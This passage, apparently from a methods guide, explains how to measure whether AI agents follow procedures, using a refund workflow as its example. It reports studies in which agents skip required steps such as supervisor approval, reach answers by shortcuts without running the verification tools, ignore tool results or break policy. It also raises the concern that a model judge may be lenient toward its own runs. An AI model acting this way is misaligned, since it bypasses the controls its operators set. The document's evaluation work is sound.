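This probably explains many of the correct answers that failed. Elkoussy and Perez wanted to detect answers that came from a model's memory. However, with the default prompt, correct answers without support in the files made up 51% of answers about the least popular projects and only 23% for the most popular. Models should remember obscure projects least, so memory is an unlikely source for most of these answers. (The projects also differed in size and complexity, which may have affected the rates.)

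The program also passed some answers it shouldn't have. It accepted a wrong file path if the agent had read that file, and it accepted any answer that contained no names to check. Under a stricter prompt that told agents to admit when they hadn't found the answer, 92% of the passing answers from the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, were refusals.

The shop could use a narrower version of this check for the refund. It would require the agent's closing message to state an amount and compare that amount with the payment tool's result. Without the first requirement, a message that states no amount would pass automatically.

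### Valid runs that fail

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 runs from four families of tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases (18.5%). Some of the benchmarks used model judges, but the rule-based ones also made mistakes, for example by requiring a single route to the result or exact wording. The experts judged whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, not whether it had followed a procedure. In a test of fidelity, requiring a single route is a mistake only if the procedure allows others.

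Some steps can come in any order. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, gives the example of lookups that don't depend on each other. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers of coding agents not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because a model may find an unexpected path that is entirely correct. That is good advice when only the result matters, but the shop can't let its agent bypass the approval.

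Evaluators can instead accept several routes. *DetourBench* (2026) describes an earlier method, CORE, which compares each run with a set of acceptable routes that people have verified. *AgentLens* collects its routes from at least two successful runs of the same task. This takes less work than verifying routes by hand, but like any reference drawn from runs, it can accept a common shortcut. AuditKIT scores each run against whichever allowed route fits it best, which makes the score optimistic, according to its documentation. Evaluators should first exclude any route that doesn't apply to the case.

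Temporal rules are more flexible because they permit everything they don't exclude, but they miss any violation that no rule covers.

### Faulty runs that pass

Xiao and colleagues' rules caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded customer-service benchmark runs in which agents had broken the policy. The team then corrected any errors in reading the most influential fact, which was whether the forbidden action had succeeded, but this raised the figure only to 75.4%. They conclude that their rules didn't cover the remaining violations. For 19 of the 23 models, the rules wrongly flagged under 1% of compliant runs. The violations that such a program reports are therefore probably real, but it is likely to undercount them.

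A single trivial rule can also dominate the results. Xiao and colleagues checked runs from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, against 37 rules. There was no task that Claude 3.7 completed correctly and without a violation on all four attempts. Nearly all its otherwise successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, Claude 3.7 passed all four attempts cleanly on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains. Evaluators should report violations rule by rule, so readers can see when this happens.

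Agents can also make the right tool call and then ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave models tools that returned values different from the ones they probably remembered, so that their answers would show which value they had used. Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result in 0.7% to 5.5% of the tasks that needed a tool. The other two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, ignored it in 11% and 30% of those tasks, respectively.

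A program can check whether an agent used a tool's result by searching the answer for the returned value, but it may miss a correct paraphrase. Claude Haiku 4.5 used tools properly in 69% of tasks according to Soni's rules alone, and in 76% when two model judges also voted.

A simple rule can catch an agent that contradicts a result that determines the next step, such as one that pays after the eligibility tool returns "no". It is harder to check whether the agent used a result that doesn't determine the next step. Suppose a colleague has written in the order's notes that the customer already received a replacement. The log will show that the agent opened the order, but a program can't detect whether the agent took the note into account unless someone anticipated the problem and wrote a rule for it.

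Rules about meaning are the hardest to automate. A program that looks for "yes" as the customer's confirmation would wrongly accept "Yes, but only if you refund the shipping too" and reject "Go ahead". A longer list of phrases would help with common replies but not with unusual ones. The shop can have a rater mark the message that counts as the confirmation, then use a program to check that it came before the payment and that the amounts match.

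## Checking records with human and model raters

Questions about meaning, such as whether a customer's reply accepts the refund, need a human or model rater. Raters make mistakes, so an evaluator has to find out how often they are wrong and in which direction.

### Preparing the raters

The standard routine for checking records in clinical research is to write a codebook, train the raters, hide the results from them, have two raters code some of the same sessions, and settle the disagreements.

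A codebook is a checklist with definitions and examples. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote one for ARC, a voice agent that leads older adults through structured health conversations, such as planning more exercise. Three annotators independently coded 60 sessions, ten of each type, then discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions.

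The raters then practise on records with agreed answers until their own answers match closely enough, which researchers call training to criterion. In *Sustained Autism Outcomes Eight Years After Early Intensive Behavioral Intervention* (Mounzer, 2026), psychologists attended a two-day workshop before testing children. Their scores reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.90, where 1 means the raters' scores agree perfectly. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), annotators practised on ten runs of an agent that operates websites. If deviations are rare, ten ordinary runs may not contain any, so the evaluator should deliberately include runs that do.

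Raters who know that a refund was correct may be more forgiving of a vague confirmation. For the same reason, Mounzer's follow-up assessors didn't know the children's earlier scores. The shop can hide the agent's name and the final result from raters, and for step 5 it can show them the conversation only up to the payment. *Counsel* (2026) similarly shows a model rater only what the agent saw at each step and what it did next.

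Raters also shouldn't see anyone else's verdict before giving their own. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge each run blind, then showed them a model's verdict and reasoning. Their agreement with the model on whether the agent had succeeded rose from 79% to 91%. Annotators changed about 17% of their judgements on success, nearly always because the model had pointed out a failure they had missed. Some of the increase therefore came from correcting mistakes, although some annotators may have deferred to the model. An evaluator can use the revised judgements to improve the final labels, but should calculate agreement from the blind ones.

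Having two people code every session is expensive, so clinical teams often double-code only 20% to 40% of sessions. Mounzer double-coded 20% of cases and found ICCs between 0.92 and 0.95 for ratings of the children. For agents, the number of deviations in the sample matters more than the percentage of runs. If 5% of 100 runs contain a deviation, a 20% sample will include about one such run, too few to show whether raters agree on deviations.

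Finally, either a third rater or the first two, after discussion, have to settle the disagreements. The settled labels go into the results, but the agreement figure should come from the original ratings, because the settled labels no longer show where the raters disagreed.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two raters check whether the customer properly confirmed the refund in 100 runs:

| | Rater B flags the run | Rater B clears it |
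|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags the run** | 2 | 3 |
| **Rater A clears it** | 3 | 92 |

The two raters agree on 94% of the runs, but in almost all of those runs neither saw a problem. Of the eight runs that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only two.

Cohen's kappa takes this into account. Each rater flags 5% of the runs. If they did so at random, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 of the runs and both would clear 0.95 × 0.95, for a chance agreement of 90.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters cover:

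κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

Kappa is also imprecise when there are few flags. If rater B had flagged one more of the runs that rater A flagged, kappa would have been 0.52.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, found a similar problem in real runs. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results, and used a program to detect whether the agents re-checked a calculation. A human reviewer agreed with the program on 67 of 81 runs (83%), but kappa was only 0.29. The reviewer found genuine re-checking in just six runs, so a program that always output "no re-check" would have matched the reviewer more often (93%). The program they used flagged 16 runs, but only four contained genuine re-checks, because it counted any repeated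 calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

The reviewer could see the program's labels, which may have inflated the agreement. Adeniji and colleagues therefore asked two other people to label 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any labels. They agreed with each other no better than the reviewer had agreed with the program (κ = 0.29). If people can't agree on what counts as a re-check, nobody can say how accurately a program or a model detects one, so the codebook needs improving first.

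Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had models judge the same texts repeatedly. On one question, the verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but a version of kappa for many ratings was only 0.52. Shergadwala prefers Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance and came to 0.996. But AC1 would also give the two refund raters 0.93, even though they mostly flagged different runs. Kappa is more informative when the purpose is to find rare deviations. It is better still for the evaluator to publish all four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

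### Consistent verdicts and inconsistent reasons

Model raters are cheap enough to use on every record. They can also judge the same record many times, which shows whether their verdicts are consistent but not whether they are correct.

Shergadwala tested four models as raters, from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 to Llama 3.1 405B. Each judged 320 performance reviews and statements of career goals against yes-or-no questions taken from the writing instructions. Some questions were objective, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and others were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive. Each model judged each text 90 times at the setting that minimises random variation, for 115,200 judgements in all.

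The verdicts were the same more than 99% of the time on average. To measure how stable the reasons were, Shergadwala grouped equivalent justifications and calculated the share in the largest group. This share was over 90% when the model could quote a specific phrase from the text, but between 35% and 83% for subjective questions. It was lowest, at 19%, for the word limit in performance reviews. A model might count 185 words in a review one time and 192 another, and conclude both times that the review was within the limit.

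A verdict can be right even when the reasons given for it vary. The grouping treated 185 and 186 words as different reasons, although both are within the limit, and a rater can support a judgement about tone with many different examples. But a word count that keeps changing can't be good evidence, which supports Shergadwala's advice to use a program for anything countable. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it can't show how often the models were right.

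The study also left out conditional instructions, such as "if the refund is above $500, get approval". A rater who sees only the final text can't tell whether the condition applied. The full record of a refund makes it possible to check, but the study provides no evidence about how well models do this.

### What confirmed flags leave out

One way to test a model rater is to have people check the deviations it reports. Cao and colleagues did this for GPT-5, which they used to judge customer-service runs by three models. The table shows how many of the reported deviations they confirmed.

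| Findings checked | How they checked them | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 67 unnecessary calls | A program looked for actions outside the expected set | 89.6% |
| 171 harmful or disallowed actions | The same program | 90.6% |
| 150 randomly chosen findings of other kinds | People read them | 89.3% |
| All 131 successful airline runs with a reported violation | People read them | 93.8–95.2%, depending on the agent |

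The program's confirmation is fairly weak evidence, because any action outside the expected set was enough to confirm a finding. But human checks gave similar figures, so most of GPT-5's findings were probably real.

All these figures measure *precision*, the share of reported deviations that are real, but not *sensitivity*, the share of real deviations that the rater reports. A rater that reported only the ten most obvious deviations in 1,000 runs could have perfect precision and miss hundreds of others.

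The difference matters because GPT-5, the judge, was also one of the three agents and had the best results. Its precision as a judge was about the same for all three, so it doesn't seem to have reported false deviations more often for the other two. But if it was biased towards its own runs, it would probably miss deviations in them, and checking only the deviations it reported can't reveal that. People would also have to read some of the runs in which it found none. Cao and colleagues also gave the judge information about the correct solution to each task, so it wasn't blind to the expected result.

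### Measuring missed deviations

Viranda and colleagues did look for missed deviations. They gave GPT-5.4-mini their codebook, the protocol for each type of session and four coded examples, and had it rate 449 sessions for which required components ARC had delivered and which of ARC's turns departed from the protocol ("drift"). An annotator who hadn't helped develop the reference labels coded 12 new sessions, and the first author then helped settle doubtful cases. Neither had seen the model's ratings. The team made a second comparison on 36 of the sessions they had used to write the codebook.

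| What the model rated | ICC with people, 12 new sessions | ICC with people, 36 earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of structural components delivered | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Share of evidence-based components delivered | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Share of turns with drift | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The figures for the new sessions are better but very uncertain. With only 12 sessions, the 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds of component run from 0.49 to 0.95 and from 0.34 to 0.91.

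In the new sessions, people found 30 turns with drift. The model flagged 15 of them and no false ones, so its precision was 100% and its sensitivity 50%. Doubling the model's rate would not reliably give the true rate of drift in the whole study, because in the 36 earlier sessions the model flagged slightly more drift than people did, and often in different sessions. The team sensibly treats its results on drift as exploratory.

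The model was better at judging whether required components were present than at noticing departures. This may be because a list of components defines what the rater has to check, while an agent can depart from a protocol in countless ways. For the refund, a model rater may therefore be more reliable on the eight steps than on a general question such as "Did the agent do anything it shouldn't have?" The list of forbidden acts should help, because the rater can check them one at a time.

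Real deviations may be too rare to measure sensitivity well, so an evaluator can plant some. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and introduced a fault into one step. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a small model that saw only the customer's request and the reply had no way to detect them. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the correct versions just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 correct runs.

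An evaluator who plants faults should report how often the rater flags the original runs. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Removing an approval leaves a clear gap in the record, whereas an agent that misreads a rule may give a plausible explanation for what it did.

### Raters for computer-use agents

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to judge because much of the record is screenshots. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, a model rater for these agents. It writes its criteria from the task before processing the run, because a model that writes and applies criteria at the same time tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and scores the agent's conduct separately from the result.

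The team compared its scores for conduct with human ratings of two sets of runs:

| | 140 runs, rated in-house | 106 runs, rated by outside annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that people failed but the verifier passed | 4% | 20% |
| Runs that people passed but the verifier failed | 24% | 29% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The first row shows percentages of the runs that human raters failed, and the second shows percentages of those they passed. The team had repeatedly adjusted the verifier to improve its agreement on the first set, so the second set is probably a better guide to new runs.

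The kappa of 0.43 is only slightly below the 0.45 that the outside annotators reached with each other when they judged the agent's conduct blind. They agreed more with each other (0.57) than with the verifier (0.39) on whether the agent had succeeded. The annotators agreed with each other less about conduct than about success, so fidelity ratings need especially clear definitions.

A newer model can make a rater stricter as well as more accurate. The team replaced the model in an older rater, WebVoyager's, with GPT-5.2. On the in-house runs, the share of bad conduct that the rater passed fell from 52% to 10%, but the share of good conduct that it failed rose from 31% to 49%. An evaluator who changes the rating model mid-study could therefore mistake a stricter rater for a decline in the agent's fidelity.

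### Correcting the rate of deviations

If evaluators know a rater's error rates, they can correct its results. They need its sensitivity and its *specificity*, the share of clean runs that it clears. The flagged runs are a mixture of real deviations and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model raters:

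true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a rater with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 7% of refund runs. The estimated true deviation rate is (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.85, or about 2.4%. In 1,000 runs, the rater would flag about 21 of the 24 runs with deviations, but also about 49 of the 976 clean ones. About 70% of its flags would be false alarms, even though it judges 95% of clean runs correctly.

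When deviations are rare, the correction depends heavily on the rater's specificity. If the evaluator had estimated specificity from 100 clean runs and the rater had wrongly flagged five of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. The true deviation rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 6%. Reporting 2.4% without this range would overstate the estimate's precision.

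A rater's error rates can also differ from one agent to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify using the same correction for several models. Suppose two agents each deviate in 5% of runs, and the rater has a specificity of 0.95 for both. If it catches 90% of the first agent's deviations but only half of the second's, it will flag 9.25% of the first agent's runs and 7.25% of the second's. Correcting both rates with a sensitivity of 0.90 gives 5.0% and 2.6%, so the second agent seems to deviate about half as often as the first, even though their true rates are equal. Measuring error rates separately for each agent is particularly important when the rating model is also one of the agents being evaluated.

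An imperfect rater can still be useful for ranking agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 combinations of judging method and model. Those with a higher average of sensitivity and specificity tended to rank the agents more like people did (a rank correlation of 0.87). But these judges rated task success, and ranking agents by rare deviations from a procedure would probably be harder, because false alarms could easily outnumber the differences in deviations between agents.

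### How many runs to check

Suppose a careful rater reads 60 randomly chosen refunds and finds no deviations. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 60 clean runs in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The shop can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. A handy approximation for this upper bound is 3 divided by the number of runs, so it would take about 300 clean runs to bring it down to 1%. (Mohammadi gives a bound of 3.6% for 100 clean runs, rather than 3%, because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

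This calculation assumes the rater catches every deviation. If the rater catches only half, as the care-assistant rater did with drift in the new sessions, the bound for 60 runs rises to nearly 10%.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to rule out missed deviations. Take the rater that flagged 70 of 1,000 refunds, and suppose that people confirm 21 of the flags, then read 60 of the 930 cleared runs and find no deviations. Up to 5% of the cleared runs, or about 45, could contain a deviation, so the rater may have caught as few as a third of all deviations. Planted faults can help because the evaluator can create as many as necessary.

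An audit should include both flagged and cleared runs, because the errors may all be on one side. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of the test scripts in a benchmark for computer-use agents. Every run that the scripts passed was a real success, but among the runs they failed, one annotator found 37 that should have passed and the other found 35.

### Random and targeted samples

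A random sample is the simplest way to estimate how often an agent deviates, but it is an inefficient way to find deviations in rare situations. If only 50 of 1,000 refunds are above $500, a random sample of 60 will contain about three of them. An agent could skip the supervisor's approval for these larger refunds fairly often without the sample showing it.

Clinical trial units check more where the risk is greater. *Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* (Tudur Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) describes a unit in Liverpool that starts each trial by listing what could go wrong and how serious it would be. Its staff generally check every consent form, because consent protects the participants' rights. For some other problems, they set a threshold in advance. For example, if more than 5% of a hospital's patients lack data on the main outcome, they contact the hospital, then visit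 if the problem persists.

The shop could similarly review every refund above $500 and a random sample of smaller ones. It could decide in advance to review more of the smaller refunds if over 5% of the sample contained an important deviation.

The shop can't treat a targeted sample as random, however. Suppose the raters find important deviations in 10 of the 50 large refunds and in 3 of 60 randomly chosen smaller ones. Adding these together gives 13 out of 110, or 12%. But large refunds make up only 5% of all refunds, so the shop has to weight the two rates, which gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.75%. The unweighted figure is about twice as high because the shop checked a larger share of the refunds where it expected problems.

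## Scoring the fidelity of a run

To compare runs, an evaluator has to turn the judgements that a program or a rater made about each step into a score. The table applies five scoring rules to four runs in which an agent refunded $620. In one run, the agent followed the whole procedure. In the other three, it left out the case note, skipped the supervisor's approval, or asked the customer to confirm only after it had paid.

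| Score | Complete | No case note | No approval | Late confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps present | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Weighted share, order checked | 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| All-or-nothing, order checked | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Critical-step gate, order checked | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weighted share of at least 80% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The share of steps is the fraction of applicable steps that the agent did. In the weighted share, each of the four critical steps (authentication, eligibility, confirmation and approval) has a weight of 3, and every other step has a weight of 1. The weights add up to 16, so a missing approval lowers the weighted share by 3/16. A run passes the critical-step gate if the agent did every applicable critical step correctly, regardless of the other steps.

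### What each score hides

Under the plain share, a missing approval lowers the score as much as a missing case note, and the agent that asked for confirmation too late gets full marks. Checking the order would lower that run's score to 0.875, the same as the other two faulty runs.

Weights distinguish a missing case note from a missing approval, but someone has to choose them. A weight of 3 makes one missing approval as bad as three minor omissions, and the shop may think that no number of case notes makes up for a missing approval. Larger weights have a limited effect, because with four critical steps and four others, a run that fails only one critical step scores above 0.75 however much the critical steps weigh. The same mistake also lowers the score more when fewer steps apply. On a $300 order, which needs no approval, the weights add up to 13 and a late confirmation gives 10/13, or 0.77.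 Alignment fitness and AgentLTL's compliance score also let correct steps make up for a serious failure.

All-or-nothing scoring needs no weights, but it doesn't show how serious a failure was, and its scores are hard to compare between procedures of different lengths. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, will complete 92% of eight-step procedures without a mistake but only 61% of 50-step ones.

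The critical-step gate comes closest to the shop's own judgement, because the shop has already decided which failures it can't accept. But the gate shows only whether the agent passed every critical step, so an agent that never writes a case note can pass every time, and an agent that fails one critical step gets the same result as one that fails all four. The shop should also fail any run that contains a serious forbidden act. Otherwise an agent that completes all eight steps and then pays the customer twice would pass.

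A pass threshold discards information from any score it is applied to. With a threshold of 0.80, all four refunds pass, even when the steps are weighted. If the critical steps had a weight of 5 instead of 3, the runs with the missing approval and the late confirmation would both score 0.79 and fail. Either weight would be hard to defend as the correct one.

Some evaluators give partial credit. *Measuring fidelity of delivery of the Community Occupational Therapy in Dementia-UK intervention* gave a component 2 points if the therapist did it, 1 if they did it to some extent and 0 if they didn't. For example, using open questions to explore two to four topics instead of five or more earned 1 point. The shop could similarly give half credit for a case note that leaves out the amount. It shouldn't give half credit for an approval of $480 on a $620 refund, because no supervisor has approved paying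 $620.

The dementia team also gave a zero to components that didn't apply, to get a conservative estimate. A therapist who assessed the patient's home in the first session therefore got no points for that component in the second and third. A score like this can't reach 100% even if the therapist does everything right, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether fidelity was high enough.

### Whole sessions and single components

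Behaviour analysts have a similar choice when they assess discrete-trial instruction, a way of teaching autistic children in short, repeated trials. In each trial, a technician gets the child's attention, gives an instruction, prompts the child if necessary and rewards a correct response. An observer can mark every component of every trial or give the whole session one score.

*Only as good as the tools in our toolbox* (Niland, Laddaga Gavidia and colleagues) describes several ways to score fidelity on a checklist of ten components. Suppose two technicians each teach ten trials. The first leaves out the prompt every time but does everything else correctly. The second makes one mistake per trial, each time in a different component.

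| Score | Always omits the prompt | A different mistake each time |
|---|---|---|
| Components done correctly, over all trials | 90% | 90% |
| Trials without any mistake | 0% | 0% |
| Components correct in every trial | 90% | 0% |
| Rate for each component | 0% for the prompt, 100% for the rest | 90% for each |

Only the last two rows distinguish the technicians, and only the last shows that the first technician needs to learn to prompt. Rating scales lose detail as well. On the five-point scale that Niland and colleagues describe, technicians who carry out a component correctly 80% and 99% of the time both get a 4.

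Bergmann and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Multiple Methods to Measure Procedural Fidelity of Discrete-trial Instruction*, tested such methods on technicians who were teaching a child with autism. When observers scored components, a global score and both three-point and five-point ratings tended to overestimate fidelity and mask errors, while all-or-nothing scoring was unlikely to mask them. When observers scored trials, the global score and the five-point rating came close to the detailed record, the three-point rating was too high and all-or-nothing scoring was too low. The detailed record took the longest to complete. This is a serious drawback when a person is watching video, but much less of one when a program is reading a log.

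Even the rate for each component can't show which mistakes follow one another. *Assessing the Within‐Trial Treatment Integrity of Discrete‐Trial Teaching Programs Using Sequential Analysis* uses a transition matrix, a table of how often each step comes directly after each other step. The matrix revealed sequences of errors that a percentage could not. A matrix for the refund agent might show that the agent usually goes from the calculation to the confirmation but goes straight to the payment in 20% of runs, so the shop would know where to add a check.

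For the refund, the most useful measures are therefore the share of runs that pass the gate and a separate rate for each step. An agent that always skips the approval and an agent that skips a different step each time both have an average share of 0.875, but the shop would respond to them differently.

### Where the 80% threshold comes from

Many clinical researchers call fidelity high if it is at least 80%. The plan in *Process evaluation for the STAMINA randomised controlled trial*, for instance, counts 80–100% as high, 51–79% as moderate and 0–50% as low, "in line with the literature". *Behavior Change Techniques in Digital Health Interventions for Midlife Women* (Sediva, Cartwright and colleagues, 2022) attributes the 80% and 50% figures to work by Borrelli. Afsharnejad and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Borrelli and colleagues for a cut-off of 0.80.

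Those two reviews apply the threshold to a checklist of what a study did to protect fidelity, such as standardising how it trained the providers. The STAMINA plan applies it to what staff do in a session. Evidence for one use wouldn't support the other, because a study can report 80% of the recommended safeguards while its therapists deliver half the treatment.

*Scoping review of fidelity strategies used in behaviour change trials* found no consensus even on how many of the checklist's safeguards a study needs for high fidelity, and used 50% as its own threshold for good practice.

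Some evidence supports a few thresholds. *An Intervention for Sensory Difficulties in Children with Autism* used a scale on which more than 80 points out of 100 is acceptable. Raters using it could tell the therapy from other approaches with 92% accuracy. *Development and Evaluation of a Fidelity Instrument for PEARLS*, which concerns a programme for older adults with depression, derived a cut-off of 77 from the scores of counsellors who did and didn't work in the programme. The cut-off correctly identified 77% of the programme's counsellors and 67% of the others. Weighting the items improved the instrument slightly, raising the chance that a counsellor from the programme would outscore one from outside it from 77% to 81%.

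These cut-offs help to recognise a treatment but don't establish how much of it a patient needs. For discrete-trial instruction, the paper on sequential analysis puts the level for optimal learning at 90% or more. *Measuring implementation fidelity of school-based obesity prevention programmes* concludes that researchers still have to find out what level makes such programmes effective. The required level probably differs between treatments and between components of a single treatment.

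Researchers also don't always keep to the thresholds they set. In *A complex behaviour change intervention delivered by dental nurses*, Lowers, Christiansen and colleagues (2025) scored 472 recorded sessions in which nurses encouraged patients to see a dentist regularly. Few sessions reached the threshold, but the team still judged fidelity to be high because it ranged from 75% to 85% across the parts of the intervention. That may be a fair description of the sessions, but it suggests that the threshold had little influence on the conclusion.

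Whether an 80% threshold applies to each part of a checklist or to the overall score also matters. Before working alone, the nurses had to score at least 80% on every part of the checklist within one session. To check whether their skills later declined, the team used an overall threshold of 80%. A nurse who scores 95% on one part and 70% on another of equal length would pass the second test but not the first.

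None of this evidence supports an 80% threshold for the refund agent. With eight equally weighted steps, that threshold allows the agent to fail any one step. *An Auditory–Vocal Package for Story Recall in Chinese Children with Autism* reports fidelity more informatively. Fidelity in its test sessions averaged 94%, with a low of 87%. The paper adds that the lapses in the lowest-scoring sessions were minor, such as a slightly late question, and that nobody accidentally prompted or rewarded a child, which would have spoiled the test.

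### Giving the agent one step at a time

The largest experiment by Schabert and Peters shows how much a finding can depend on the threshold. They tested whether agents follow a procedure more closely when they can see only the current step. In one group of runs, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released each new step only after the agent reported what it had done in the previous one. Both groups used the same rewritten procedures. The experiment covered four models, 13 business domains and 15,475 runs.

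Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. They also measured path consistency, the share of adherent runs that followed the most common sequence of tool calls. They left one domain out of both measures because its procedure branched too widely.

| Model | Adherent, whole procedure | Adherent, one step at a time | Most common path, whole procedure | Most common path, one step at a time |
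|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 53% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 65% | 78% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 70% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 74% | 79% |

Delivering one step at a time raised adherence for every model, and most for the smallest, Ministral. The gains in path consistency were statistically significant only for DeepSeek and GLM. This method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per run, mainly because the agent had to reread the growing conversation at each step.

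The difference was most striking in the "know your business" domain, where the agent has to verify companies. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of a model's correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that were not adherent. For DeepSeek, 36 of its 73 correct answers did. Schabert and Peters say the agent used no verification tools in these runs, but their measure shows only that it called fewer than half of the expected tools.

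When models received one step at a time, correct answers from non-adherent runs disappeared for three of them, and Ministral gave three. DeepSeek's total fell from 73 correct answers to 35, almost entirely because it lost these shortcuts, while its correct answers from adherent runs only fell from 37 to 35. Shortcuts were unusually common in this domain. Across all 12 domains, correct answers from non-adherent runs made up 2.1% to 4.5% of runs when models received the whole procedure, and 0.2% to 0.3% when they received one step at a time.

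Part of this effect follows from the design, as Schabert and Peters acknowledge. An agent can't easily jump to the answer if the server hasn't released the later steps. The experiment also changed several things at once. The agents saw shorter instructions, couldn't look ahead, and received extra guidance with each step, such as being told to treat an empty tool result as a success. Any of these could have contributed to the rise in adherence.

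### Half the tools or all of them

The improvement in adherence appears at any threshold from 30% to 70% of the expected tools. If a run has to include all of them, adherence with one step at a time instead falls from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.

Combining the two thresholds shows what happened. The figures below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Expected tools called | GLM, whole procedure | GLM, one step at a time | Kimi, whole procedure | Kimi, one step at a time |
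|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 84% | 89% | 83% |
| At least half, but not all | 5% | 15% | 6% | 16% |
| Fewer than half | 8% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

One-step delivery nearly eliminated runs in which the agent called fewer than half of the expected tools, but it roughly tripled runs in which the agent called at least half and missed some. The share of runs with any omission rose from 13% to 16% for GLM and from 11% to 17% for Kimi. An agent can still miss a tool because the server moves on when the agent reports that it has finished a step, whether or not it called the tool. One-step delivery looks better if the shop mainly fears that its agent will abandon the procedure altogether, but it may be worse if a single missing tool could be the supervisor's approval.

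Whether the extra omissions were real depends on the reference set, the list of tools the evaluator expects in each case. For procedures without branches, Schabert and Peters used the tools that the procedure prescribes. For a branching procedure about email, they used the correct answer to identify the branch and therefore the tools. For customer service and video classification, they took the lists from correct runs with the whole procedure.

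A list like that favours the group it came from. Suppose the shop's procedure let the agent confirm eligibility by either looking up the order date or checking the warranty. If most agents with the whole procedure look up the date, the list will contain the date lookup, and an agent that correctly checks the warranty will seem to have skipped a tool. This could explain some of the reversal. A list drawn from the one-step runs would favour that group instead, so the benchmark can't show which group was more complete.

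The choice of reference set also affects the share of runs that were both correct and adherent. One-step delivery changed this share by −2.9 percentage points for GLM and −1.7 for Kimi. Without the two domains whose lists came from runs, the changes were +0.7 and +0.9. Of these four changes, only GLM's −2.9 was statistically significant. For DeepSeek, leaving out the two domains increased the gain from 0.4 points to a clear 5.0. The reference set may not be the only reason for these shifts. One-step delivery also did the most damage in video classification, perhaps because the agent needed to look ahead to choose the right branch.

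An evaluator who uses a threshold should therefore report results at several thresholds, including 100%. For a procedure as short as the refund, listing the required steps for each case by hand is even better, because it removes the need for a lenient threshold.

### Repeated runs

The shop will use its agent on many similar refunds, so it needs to know how the agent behaves when the same case recurs. Average fidelity measures this only partly, so the evaluator can also estimate the chance that all *k* runs comply, and measure path consistency. The table compares three imaginary agents that each handle the same $620 refund ten times.

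| Agent | Average share of steps | Runs that pass the gate | Chance that three runs all pass | Runs on the most common path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always skips the approval | 0.875 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Skips the approval in two runs, otherwise identical | 0.975 | 80% | 47% | 80% |
| Always complies, but gets the approval before the confirmation in half the runs | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and in 56 of them all three runs passed, which gives 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed pass rate gives 0.8³, or 51%, but with so few runs this method tends to overestimate the chance that all three runs pass.

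With several cases, the evaluator should do this calculation for each case and then average the results. Suppose an agent passes 80% of all its runs. If it has an 80% chance of passing each case, three runs of a case will all pass about 51% of the time. If it always passes eight cases out of ten and always fails the other two, the average is 80%, however many times it runs each case. The shop could then have a person handle the two kinds of case the agent fails, whereas an agent that occasionally fails on every kind of case could mishandle any refund.

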